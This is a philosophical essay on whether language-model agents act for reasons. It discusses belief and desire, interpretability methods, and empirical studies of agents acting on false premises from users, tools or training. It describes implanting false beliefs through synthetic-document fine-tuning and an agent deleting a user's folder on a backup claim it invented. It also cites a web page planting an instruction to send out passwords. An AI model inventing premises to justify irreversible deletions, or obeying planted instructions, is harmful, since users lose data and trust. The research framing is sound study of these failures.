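The agent had an instruction to free disk space. If it had a desire to do so, that desire might be the instruction itself, a disposition that training produced, or a combination of the two.

Smith defines a desire as a state that persists when the subject perceives that it is unsatisfied, and by this definition the user's instruction has a surprisingly good claim to be a desire. The instruction stays in the context window when a command shows that the disk is still full, and the agent goes on looking for things to delete. But the instruction has this effect only on a certain kind of model. A model fresh from pre-training, which has learned only to predict text, might continue the request with another request, as if it were completing a list. Post-training makes a model inclined to do what users ask, though this inclination has no particular goal until a user gives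 an instruction.

An employee is in a similar position. Her manager asks her to clear a storeroom and she does, although she has no interest in the storeroom. The request came from her manager, so it isn't her own desire. A Humean would say that she wants to do her job, or to be helpful, and believes that clearing the storeroom is what her manager asked for. In Davidson's terms, she has a pro-attitude towards actions that her manager has asked for, and she believes that this is one of them. On this account, the AI agent's pro-attitude would be its trained inclination to do as users ask, and the instruction would give it a belief about what the user wants. Freeing space, which is the user's purpose, would then be a means to the agent's end of doing as users ask.

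Goldstein and Levinstein argue that an agent's dependence on instructions weakens the case for desire. Because a user sets the agent's objectives, they say, the desires an interpreter attributes to it are parasitic on the user's instructions. The comparison with the employee suggests that this problem is less serious than it looks, since people take on most of their particular goals at work from others, and the goals are still theirs while they pursue them. But the employee also has other desires, which explain why she goes along with the request and when she would refuse, and an agent needs something that plays the same role.

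Raphaël Millière has argued that the training methods now in use produce only shallow tendencies, which small changes in the prompt can upset. Pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all shape behaviour at once, and no clear hierarchy of goals unites them. Shanahan makes a related complaint that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, so that it hardly seems to be pursuing a single goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and offer two possible replies:

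- Each conversation might involve a separate agent. An agent that wants to beat someone at chess today need not have anything in common with the one that was writing poetry yesterday.
- One stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the different behaviour. If so, some of the instability would come from a difference between what the model believes and what it writes.

The first reply is enough for psychologism, which needs only a desire that lasts as long as the action. Even a brief urge to drink a can of paint is a pro-attitude. The second reply would supply the standing desire that the employee has, but it threatens to explain too much. Nearly anything a chatbot does can be made to look like an attempt to please, just as nearly anything a person does can be made to look selfish. For the reply to be informative, its defenders have to say what the model would do without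 this goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that it remains open whether the models have the dispositions to act that belief and desire require. The two expect this question to be easier to settle if beliefs and desires are internal states with the right function, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. On the interpretationist view, having beliefs and desires depends on behaviour across many circumstances, and there is far less evidence of such behaviour for language models than for people.

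### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then see what the model does with it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared ways of getting a language model to accept a false claim. The simplest was to state the claim in the prompt. Other methods edited the model's weights directly, in places that seem to store the relevant knowledge. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents consistent with the claim, and researchers train the target model on them.

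A model could learn to repeat a sentence without believing it, so it isn't enough to ask whether the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues measured what they call the *depth* of a belief, using three criteria:

- whether the model applies the claim in related contexts, including rough numerical estimates that are several logical steps away from it,
- whether it stands by the claim when it examines its own answer or when someone challenges it, and
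- whether probes find that it represents the claim in the same way as things it really knows.

Suppose the documents describe a river as twice its actual length. A model that has merely learned the sentence will give the false length when asked for it, but may use the true length to estimate how long a barge takes to get from the source to the sea. A model that also uses the false length in that estimate is using the claim as a premise.

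Prompting and direct editing did not implant claims deeply. Training on synthetic documents often did, and the implanted claims then behaved much like genuine knowledge. When a claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the models held it less firmly, and the probes could distinguish it from what the models knew.

The first criterion is the most important for the theory of reasons, because a belief that never affected any other conclusion could hardly be part of a reason for acting. The second is more ambiguous, because on both Helton's and Smith's accounts a believer gives up a belief when the evidence against it is strong. Standing by a claim is therefore a sign of belief only when the challenge is weak. A model that kept giving the false length after seeing a reliable map would be behaving less like a believer.

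These results give a defender of psychologism a case close to the petrol drinker's, in which a system reasons from a falsehood in the same way it reasons from truths. If implanted claims and real knowledge have the same effects and a probe can't distinguish them, it is natural to suppose that both involve the same kind of state. But this supports only the belief half of Davidson's pair, since reasoning from a claim to an estimate requires no particular desire. The failure of prompting also suggests that an agent may hold a false claim in its context window, as in the folder case, less deeply than one it acquired in training. But an agent can still act on a shallow belief. A man who misreads a departure board may run for the wrong platform, even if he would have corrected himself after a second look.

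### Propositional interpretability

A probe tests for one thing at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance. In 2025 Chalmers argued for a more ambitious programme, *propositional interpretability*, which aims to explain a system's behaviour and mechanisms in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting, or giving some probability to the proposition that it is hot outside. The main challenge he sets is "thought logging", building a tool that records a system's attitudes as they change over time. A reliable log for the agent that deleted the folder would show whether it believed there was a backup when it deleted the folder, and what it wanted. A defender of psychologism needs this evidence, but according to Chalmers no broad and reliable techniques for obtaining it exist yet.

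As a first step, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose treating each neuron in a network as a reason that favours some propositions and counts against others. A neuron here is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. These reasons are *epistemic*, which means they are reasons for believing something, as black clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain.

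Their method starts with a set of possible cases, such as 1,024 labelled images. A proposition is the set of cases in which it is true. A neuron's *reasons vector* is the list of its activations in all the cases. To find out how strongly the neuron favours a proposition, they begin with a probability for each case, multiply it by *e* raised to the power of the neuron's activation in that case, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. They then compare the odds of the proposition before and after:

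$$\text{strength} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{odds after the update}}{\text{odds before the update}}$$

In an invented example, a network might read any one of four reviews, all equally likely at the start.

| Case | Neuron's activation | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable film review | 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Favourable book review | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Hostile film review | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
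| Hostile book review | −1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The proposition that the review is favourable is true in the first two cases. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88, so its odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, which is *e* squared. Half the natural logarithm of *e* squared is 1, so the neuron favours the proposition with strength 1. The proposition that the review is about a film is true in the first and third cases. Its odds rise from 1 to about 2.7, which gives a strength of 0.5. The same neuron favours two unrelated propositions to different degrees, as real neurons often seem to.

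To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add up their reasons vectors. Suppose a second neuron has activations of 0, 1, 0 and 1. It counts against the review's being about a film, with strength −0.5, and is neutral on whether it is favourable. The sum of the two vectors is 2, 2, 0 and 0. Together the neurons favour the proposition that the review is favourable with strength 1, and no longer say anything about films. (Strengths don't always add up as neatly as this.)

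Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using sentences from film reviews. They first found the neurons that most strongly favour a positive or a negative verdict. The model then classified 500 new sentences with 91.2% accuracy. When Hornischer and Leitgeb altered a handful of the neurons they had found in the last layer, 97.9% of the model's correct "positive" answers changed to "negative", and 98.6% of its correct "negative" answers changed to "positive". So the neurons that the method selects do influence the output.

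These reasons fall well short of motivating reasons. A reason to believe that a folder has a backup is not yet a reason to delete the folder, and nothing in the method corresponds to a desire. The method also works on a network that only recognises handwritten digits. Few people would credit that network with beliefs, so the method's success on a language model can't show that the model has any. And in the experiments, the researchers set the starting probabilities by treating all the cases as equally likely. The calculation shows what a believer with those probabilities should conclude from a neuron's activations, but not whether the network is such a believer.

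### Reasons within an agent's own model

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) start from desire. They define the intention with which an agent acts and connect it with the agent's reasons for choosing the action. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would not need to water them, so she waters them to make them grow. In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

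The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, together with a number for how good each result is for the agent. Applied to the folder, with invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. Let freeing space be worth 1 to the agent and the effort of deleting something cost 0.1. Deleting the folder is then worth 0.9, and doing nothing is worth 0.
2. Hold fixed that the space becomes free, whatever the agent does. Doing nothing is now worth 1, which is at least as good as 0.9. So the agent intended to free space.
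3. Hold fixed instead that the user's photographs are lost, while the space stays full unless the agent deletes something. Doing nothing is still worth 0. So the agent did not intend to lose the photographs.

When an agent acts for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, the definition holds a group of outcomes fixed together. The group must be as small as possible, so that it doesn't include side effects.

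Ward and colleagues apply this test within the agent's own causal model, which represents the world as the agent takes it to be. In a familiar philosophical example they use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. The definition therefore works for agents who are mistaken. When someone acts on a false belief, his intentions depend on his own model, just as Williams's petrol drinker acts on the belief he has.

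However, the reasons that Ward and colleagues define are all outcomes, and they prove that an agent can't intend an outcome it doesn't think it can influence. Deleting the folder can't influence whether it already has a backup, so the existence of a backup can't be one of the agent's reasons in their sense. Nor can the café's being on Beech Street be one of Sam's. Their definition captures what an agent is trying to achieve, which corresponds to Davidson's pro-attitude. The agent's premises appear only in the causal model used to compare outcomes.

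Since researchers can't easily read a system's causal model, Ward and colleagues also give a test that uses behaviour alone. They change the situation so that an outcome is already guaranteed, and see whether the system changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023:

- A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help.
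- With an instruction to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" and carried on when the user said "apple".
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

Taken at face value, the last result means that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The user's remark changed a belief on the first explanation, and what the model was pursuing on the second. The behaviour is the same either way, so this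 test can't tell the two apart. The interpreter of the deleted folder faced the same difficulty.

They present the test partly as an answer to Shanahan, since it lets researchers use the word "intends" with a precise meaning. But that meaning may not be the ordinary one. They say the behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts to changes, and that it is more appropriate the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own model if the agent makes the best choice under every change to its actual environment and adapts only when it gains by doing so. They suggest that GPT-4 came close enough for the result to apply approximately. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it has invented a backup is not making the best choice in its actual environment, so the proof doesn't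 cover cases where the agent acts on a mistaken model of the world.

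## Can facts or propositions be a language model's reasons?

According to psychologism, an agent has a motivating reason only if it has the right mental states. A non-psychologist can start instead from what the agent relied on. In 2022, Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith used that idea to explain what decision support systems do. These systems make a recommendation but leave the decision to a person.

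Baum and colleagues hold that a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output, such as whether it recommends a job applicant. The information may be false. A person can eat spinach for the reason that it is a good source of iron, although it isn't, and a system can likewise base a recommendation on an error in its data. So far this looks like propositionalism. But philosophers usually add that a motivating reason favours the action "in the agent's eyes", and a hiring program may not have a point of view. They therefore read "in the agent's eyes" functionally, so that a system can treat information as a reason without being aware of it.

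In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen 2025), Schmidt holds that no AI system so far has a broad range of genuine mental abilities, and she suspects that real understanding may depend on consciousness. The functional notion of reasons fits this view, because a system could have reasons in that sense without having a mind.

### The hiring case

Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important post. He puts one applicant, April, among his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, earned excellent grades at Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system ranks her in the top ten but outside the top three.

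The system may be biased against April, who is a Black woman. Or it may have found something that Herbert missed, for example that applicants with all her strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. If he knows only the ranking, he can't tell which, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the decision, since he doesn't know whether he is wronging April or harming his company.

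People usually resolve such disagreements by comparing reasons, so Herbert needs the system's reasons. Baum and colleagues distinguish two things he might discover:

- In a *disagreement of fact*, he and the system represent the world differently. He may believe that April has more relevant experience than the others while the system's data show that she has less.
- In a *disagreement of relation*, they accept the same facts but differ over what those facts favour, how strongly they favour it, or whether one fact stops another from counting.

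For example, suppose that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school, and that both Herbert and the system have this information. Both treat the bribe as a *disabler*, a fact that stops her Yale degree from counting in her favour. The system also counts the bribe against her, as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who in this version has few scruples, counts it in her favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. If the system's only explanation is that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, Herbert can't tell whether it counts the bribe against her, which he disagrees with, or just ignores her degree because of the bribe, which he accepts.

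The case supports a non-psychologistic notion of reasons, because Herbert and the system disagree about April and about what her history favours. Learning that the system was in a certain internal state would help him only if he could infer from it what the system was treating as true. A defender of psychologism can accept this and say that Herbert is comparing the contents of two mental states, but this reply requires the system to have mental states.

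It is harder to find out what a system's reasons are. Baum and colleagues concede that a neural network may have no decision process in which pieces of information serve as reasons, or may have one too complicated for people to follow. They suggest building a simpler system that makes nearly the same recommendations for similar cases and reading the reasons from it. *Justifiability and AI* agrees that a good explanation should supply motivating reasons, but criticises algorithms that produce such approximations, because users still can't discern what is happening inside the original model.

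Davidson's challenge also arises here. Someone can have two reasons to vacuum and act on only one of them. Two hiring systems might likewise make the same recommendation for every applicant in a certain range, although one relies on grades and the other on home addresses that correlate with good grades. So if we explain a system's recommendations using a simpler system that matches them, we could get the reason wrong.

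### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Schmidt, Baum and Speith have since defended a stronger claim. In a talk abstract in the programme for Utrecht University's workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Schmidt claims that explanations citing an AI system's practical reasons are sometimes faithful, "not mere convenient fictions". Another abstract, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, outlines an argument that starts from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems serve them so well. It also outlines replies to four objections.

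The 2022 paper suggests how such an argument might go. According to Baum and colleagues, a system that works well responds, across a broad range of situations, to facts that are normative reasons, so its good recommendations aren't luck. If a hiring system keeps choosing people who do the job well, it must be picking up on something that makes them good at it. This inference is reasonable, but it establishes less than they need. A thermostat responds reliably to the temperature, yet that doesn't make the cold its reason for turning on the heating. A system can also succeed by tracking something that merely accompanies what matters, as the system that relies on addresses does.

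Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, requires less. He relies on Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess computer's move by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then working out the best move, than by following the current through its circuits.

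Zerilli's main example is a neural network that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. The prisoner's record plays the part of the network's beliefs about the case, and the generalisations it acquired in training play the part of its background beliefs. Suppose it has learned three rules:

- A prisoner is high-risk if the offence is above 8 on a scale of seriousness and the prisoner is over 21.
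- A prisoner is high-risk if he has more than a certain number of previous offences.
- A prisoner is low-risk if he has behaved well.

We can then predict that the network will give a low score to a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence is in category 7. The network's desire is the goal of assigning scores. Zerilli doesn't claim that the network literally has beliefs and desires, but he doesn't think the words are mere metaphors either. Something in our interpretation of the network plays the role that beliefs and desires play in our interpretation of people.

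He argues that an explanation of this kind, if it is brief and predicts what the system does, is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. We accept such explanations from judges and officials without examining their brains, which are no easier to understand than a neural network. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects to this comparison because people who give reasons for their decisions often regulate their later thought and conduct to fit those reasons, whereas AI explanation systems have no such tendency. An official who says that she refused parole because the offence was serious gives us some grounds to expect her to treat other serious offences the same way.

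Although Zerilli talks about beliefs, a non-psychologist could accept most of this by keeping the contents of the beliefs and leaving out the mental states. His explanations cite such contents, for example that the offence was minor or that the prisoner is young. But he allows an explanation to be highly idealised as long as it tracks behaviour, and it is doubtful that this is enough to identify a reason. He cites Dressel and Farid's finding that two facts, a person's age and number of previous convictions, are enough to predict the scores of a risk assessment tool that uses 137 variables. For Zerilli this shows that a short list of beliefs can give real predictive insight. It also shows that an explanation can predict well and still leave out most of what the tool uses. Schmidt and her co-authors want the explanation to describe what drives the output, so they can't rely on predictive success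 to support their view.

### Graff's objection

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque systems understandable. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues, against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues, that its methods don't reveal a system's motivating reasons. Graff thinks this holds on both of the main families of views about how reasons explain.

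One family of views holds that reasons explain actions through the agent's causal or dispositional states. Someone who acts for a reason takes something to count in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to such an attitude. In the hiring case, a Yale degree may raise April's score, but that alone doesn't show that the model takes the degree to count in favour of anything. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, yet the water doesn't take the salt to count in favour of staying liquid. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raised a similar doubt about autonomous weapons.

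Hornischer and Leitgeb's method can show that a neuron favours a proposition and influences the output, but not that the network takes the proposition to favour anything, so it doesn't remove this doubt.

The other family holds that a reason explanation interprets the decision and shows it in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately. If Herbert cites April's degree, we can ask him why a degree from Yale matters for this job, and he can say that the work is difficult and that Yale's students are usually capable. His answer makes sense because we can recognise his concerns, such as finding someone competent. Graff argues that an opaque classifier has no recognisable concerns of this kind, so methods for explaining it have none to report. He recommends calling their results causal explanations, since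 talk of reasons could lead users to expect too much of the systems and rely on them too heavily.

Baum and colleagues could reply that their functional notion never included an attitude of favouring. This is a fair defence of their terminology, but it makes the hiring case harder for them, because Herbert is supposed to weigh the system's reasons against his own as he would a colleague's. He can certainly weigh the information. If applicants like April tend to leave early, he should take that into account, whether or not the system treats it as a reason.

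An interpretative account may require still more. List argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires presupposes that the agent had alternatives to choose from, and that good answers to "why" questions usually explain why the agent did one thing instead of another. Schmidt doubts that current AI systems have what she calls two-way powers, the power to do something or refrain from doing it at a given moment. If both are right, current systems lack something that belief-desire explanations presuppose, though Schmidt can still hold that these systems have reasons in her functional sense.

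### Models that put considerations into words

Graff's 2025 paper is about opaque models and the methods designed to explain them. His 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, extends the conclusion to AI systems generally. The following assessment of how far the objection applies to language models that state considerations in words is not his, and he might well reject it.

The interpretative part of the objection seems weaker against such models. Suppose an agent deletes a folder. If the user asks why, it can answer that the folder has a backup. If she asks why that matters, it can say that she could restore the files, and that she asked for more space but would presumably not want to lose her photographs. These answers show the deletion in a positive light and refer to concerns that anyone would recognise. The agent may also have compared this folder with others before choosing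 it, which supplies the contrast that List asks for.

The answers must also be accurate, but a model can produce a plausible answer whatever led to the deletion. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad raises a related problem by asking whether a short answer from Claude Sonnet meets the philosopher Robert Brandom's standard for giving reasons. According to Brandom, giving a reason means undertaking a commitment. A speaker who says the folder has a backup becomes answerable for that claim and must withdraw or repair it if it conflicts with something else she accepts.

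Given Brandom's standard and Peters's point about self-regulation, we should look at what happens after the model states its reason. In a language-model agent, the stated reason goes back into the prompt, so it can affect what the agent does next, unlike the output of a separate explanation program. We could see whether an agent that cites the backup as its reason looks for the backup when a later command casts doubt on it. An agent that carried on regardless would not be treating its statement as a commitment.

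The causal part of the objection requires a different kind of evidence, which the idea of a disabler suggests. Imagine that the agent is about to delete a folder because the folder has a backup, and then finds that the only backup is stored inside that folder. The folder still has a backup, but this no longer favours deleting it. A system that merely associates the word "backup" with permission to delete would go ahead. One that stopped and copied the backup elsewhere first would be responding to how the backup bears on deletion. If it did this reliably in unfamiliar cases, it would be natural to say that it took the backup to count in favour of deleting the folder.

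*Against Coercion* (2026) sets a weaker condition. It counts an agent as weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least some alternative situation, the agent could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would then act on it. The paper suggests that current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons. But an agent could be weakly reasons-responsive by reacting to a single explicit warning, so meeting this condition doesn't establish the attitude Graff has in mind.

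Graff could insist that even a subtle pattern of responses is not an attitude, but he would then need to explain what more a person has when she takes something to be a reason. He might draw on his dissertation, which denies that AI systems have moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase. This is more plausible for moral reasons than for reasons to delete a folder, since what counts in favour of deleting one is fairly clear and depends less on a shared way of living. The objection is convincing against a hiring classifier, which can't be asked anything, but against language-model agents it depends on evidence about how they behave.

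### The backup or the log?

A remaining worry is that a language model encounters only text, never a backup itself. Suppose the agent opens a log, finds the true line "backup completed" beside the folder's name, and deletes the folder. Was the agent's reason that the folder has a backup, or only that the log contains this line?

Suppose a system administrator, Nadia, reads the same log and deletes the same folder. She hasn't seen the backup either. But if a colleague asks why she deleted the folder, she will say that it has a backup, and non-psychologists will accept that as her reason. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which discusses whether explanations of AI should be modelled on explanatory or motivating reasons, quotes an example from Alvarez in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's knowing about the betrayal helps to explain the punch, but his reason is a fact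 about Peter. In the same way, reading the log explains how Nadia came to act on the backup, but her reason is a fact about the folder.

Sometimes a log entry is itself the reason. If Nadia's manager tells her to delete every folder that the log lists as having a backup, the entry justifies the deletion even if the backup failed. If the manager tells her to delete every folder that has a backup, the entry is only evidence that a folder should be deleted. An AI agent could receive either instruction, and what it does when the log is wrong would help to show whether it is acting on the log entry or on the existence of a backup.

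| What the agent finds | If its reason is that the folder has a backup | If its reason is that the log lists one |
|---|---|---|
| The log lists a backup, and nothing contradicts it | Deletes | Deletes |
| The log lists a backup, but the backup drive is empty | Keeps | Deletes |
| The log lists no backup, but the drive holds a copy | Deletes | Keeps |

The contents of the drive also reach the agent as text, but this does not show that its reason in the bottom row is that a list of files contains a certain name, rather than that there is a backup. Nadia would also learn about the backup from a list of files on a screen. If depending on text were enough to make the text the agent's reason, Nadia would never act on the fact that there is a backup, and most office workers would seldom act on facts about anything except what is on their screens.

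The sceptic's position also has a problem. The claim that the log lists a backup is about the world, just like the claim that the folder has one. To act on it, an agent has to represent the log as a log, with entries about folders. If a language model can't represent backups because it has only ever dealt with text, it is hard to see how it could represent logs. The sceptic should say that the line of text caused the deletion and that the agent had no motivating reason, rather than that the log was its reason. Her argument is then about whether the model's internal states are about anything outside the text. Shanahan doubts that they are, while Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that they are.

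The worry is stronger for a classifier. The hiring system receives April's application as values in a fixed set of fields, one of which records her university. Baum and colleagues say that the system's reasons are information in its data, but "information" could mean the value in the field or the fact that April went to Yale. The system's behavior doesn't show which of these is its reason, because it has no other way to learn about her education and cannot doubt the field. By contrast, an agent that can check a claim in several ways may keep relying on it when its sources for the claim change, which gives us some ground for saying that the claim itself is its reason.

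An agent that learns a fact from text may also be right only by luck. Suppose the backup program writes "backup completed" at the end of every run, even if it has copied nothing, and tonight the backup happened to work. The line is true, but the agent would have found the same line after a failure, much as the woman with the stopped clock would have left whatever the time was. On Hornsby's knowledge requirement, and on Locke's weaker one, neither the agent nor Nadia acts for the reason that the folder has a backup. If the log is reliable, the successful copying explains why the line is there, and the line explains the deletion, so the fact can guide the agent through the text.

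### What a sentence in the context window is

Sentences in a context window can come from different sources. One is a log, as with the line above. Another is the agent itself, which wrote "this folder has already been backed up" in the deleted folder case. The same words could also appear in the user's request, or in a short story that the user wants the agent to edit. Each case involves a string of characters, what the string expresses, and the fact that the string is in the window. The views about reasons disagree over which of these matters, but none takes the string alone to be a reason.

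For a defender of psychologism, the string may be only a cause of the agent's belief, like a note on a kitchen table. The belief would then be a state of the network while it processes the text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view of the Smallville agents suggests instead that a stored sentence can itself be a belief if the system uses it as one. On this view, the agent would lose the belief if the harness shortened the prompt and dropped the sentence. If the sentence only causes the belief, dropping it would not affect a belief that had already formed, but a model that begins each step from the prompt may have nowhere else to keep one.

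Freitag would add that giving a reason is expressing a belief. If the agent writes "I am deleting this folder because it has a backup", the sentence could express its reason without being its reason, but only if the agent has a belief to express. Otherwise, the "because" could at most introduce a hypothesis about the agent's own workings, like Mary's remark about her neurons. Mary's decision to unpack suggests a way to tell these two uses of "because" apart. If an agent learns before deleting the folder that there is no backup, but deletes it anyway and gives a new justification, it was not using "because" as Mary does when she gives a reason.

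Non-psychologists think the sentence conveys the reason, as a newspaper report conveys news. On Singh's propositionalism, what the sentence expresses is the agent's reason only if the agent represents it as favouring the deletion and this representation explains the deletion. A sentence in the context window that affects nothing therefore expresses a proposition but not the agent's reason. Whether a model's written reasoning affects what it does is an empirical question. Factualists also require what the sentence expresses to be true.

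The presence of the sentence is also a fact, and occasionally it is the relevant one. Suppose an agent reading a web page for a user finds a sentence telling it to send her passwords to a stranger. The agent stops and warns her. If it has a reason, the reason is that the page contains this sentence, not anything the sentence conveys about what to do. The agent treats the sentence as a sign that someone has tampered with the page, much as the man in Hyman's example treats his own conviction as a symptom.

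Under Hornsby's disjunctivism, it matters how the sentence "this folder has already been backed up" got into the context window. A command may have read it from a reliable log, or the model may have made it up. In the first case the agent may know that there is a backup and act because there is one. In the second it acts on mere belief at best, even if a backup happens to exist. Since the sentence is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires tracing its source. The labels that a harness such as Codex's puts on reasoning and command output help with this, but they don't show whether the log was reliable.

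## How do false premises come to move a language model?

An agent's false claim that "this folder has already been backed up" can come from four sources. The user may have said so by mistake. A tool may have returned it, as when a backup program logs a success after copying nothing. The model may have learned it in training, for instance from web pages that wrongly say a certain program backs up every folder. Or the model may have made it up during the run.

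Researchers can plant a falsehood in a request, a tool result or the training data and count how often a model acts on it. They can't plant a falsehood that the model makes up itself, so they study these by setting up situations that encourage it to do so.

### When the user is mistaken

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." In some runs the folder was empty, and in others the agent's search result showed that it held one item. They also ran every task without the user's claim. They tested 31 models on 16 such tasks, each with an action that the agent couldn't undo. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead, averaged over the 27 models that nearly always did so when the claim was true.

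| | The folder is empty | The folder holds one item |
|---|---|---|
| The user says it is empty | 95% | 28% |
| The user makes no claim | 83% | 67% |

The user's false statement that the folder was empty cut deletion from 67% to 28%, though it should have made deletion more likely if agents simply took the user's word. Agents also looked up the folder's contents about three times as often when the user had made the false claim, so they seem to have treated it as something to check. The claim may not have been why the remaining 28% deleted the folder. They did so although their search result showed that it contained an item, but many agents did the same when the user had not said it was empty.

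A false claim about another record had the opposite effect. A user asked an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and the search displayed one reservation but gave a count of two. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the cancellation rate rose from 65% to 78% among the 18 models that reliably acted when there really was only one match. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check the user's claims about the record they are about to change, but believe claims about other records unless the search displays those records.

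The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) never acted on a false claim of emptiness. But when a search returned only the first of two matching reservations and gave no sign of the other, they cancelled the first in 93% to 100% of runs. Caution can't help in that case, because an agent whose tools return the same thing whether there is one record or two will act without asking equally often in both situations, as Zhao and colleagues prove.

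In conversation, a model often has no record to check. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries that took the claim for granted to different degrees, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with references supporting it. Models from 2025 that wrote out their reasoning failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. The researchers then read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In about 12% of these, the model added false premises of its own by inventing evidence, almost always because the user had demanded evidence.

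### When a tool is wrong

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models use a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. The researchers replaced the relevant part of each tool's output with a falsehood before the model saw it. For example, search results named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, an office he no longer holds. The models repeated plausible falsehoods like this 68% of the time for web search, 40% for summaries and 36% for arithmetic. They also repeated absurd search results, such as ones that gave the chancellor's name as "11", in about one run in eight.

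People use search engines to learn things they don't know, so trusting one isn't in itself a mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions each model could answer correctly without a tool. The models gave up their correct answer for the false result in 56% of these cases for search, 27% for summaries and 34% for arithmetic. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated about half of the plausible falsehoods in a smaller test with web search.

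Whether a model adopts a falsehood can also depend on the falsehood's source. Six of the models adopted 40% of the wrong arithmetic results when the program returned them, but only 2% when the user supplied the same outputs. For search results, the source made little difference. The two arithmetic conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the source may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can rely on a number when a calculator returns it and reject the same number when a user reports it, much as a person might.

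### When the training data were wrong

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on text that gave several countries the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the true capitals. In direct tests, the misinformed models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time.

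Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models would use what they had learned. In a guessing game, a program lays out eight cards with city names, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four of those cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The model doesn't see the full board or know that its answers are used to make a decision. The rule picked the false capital on only 3% to 21% of boards, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained copies.

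Some of this gap comes from the rule, which can correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the gap already appears in single answers. On a question that separates the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for its truthful copies. The false training also caused errors other than picking the false capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, although it picked the false capital on only 10% more of the boards. If a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, the rule can select a third city.

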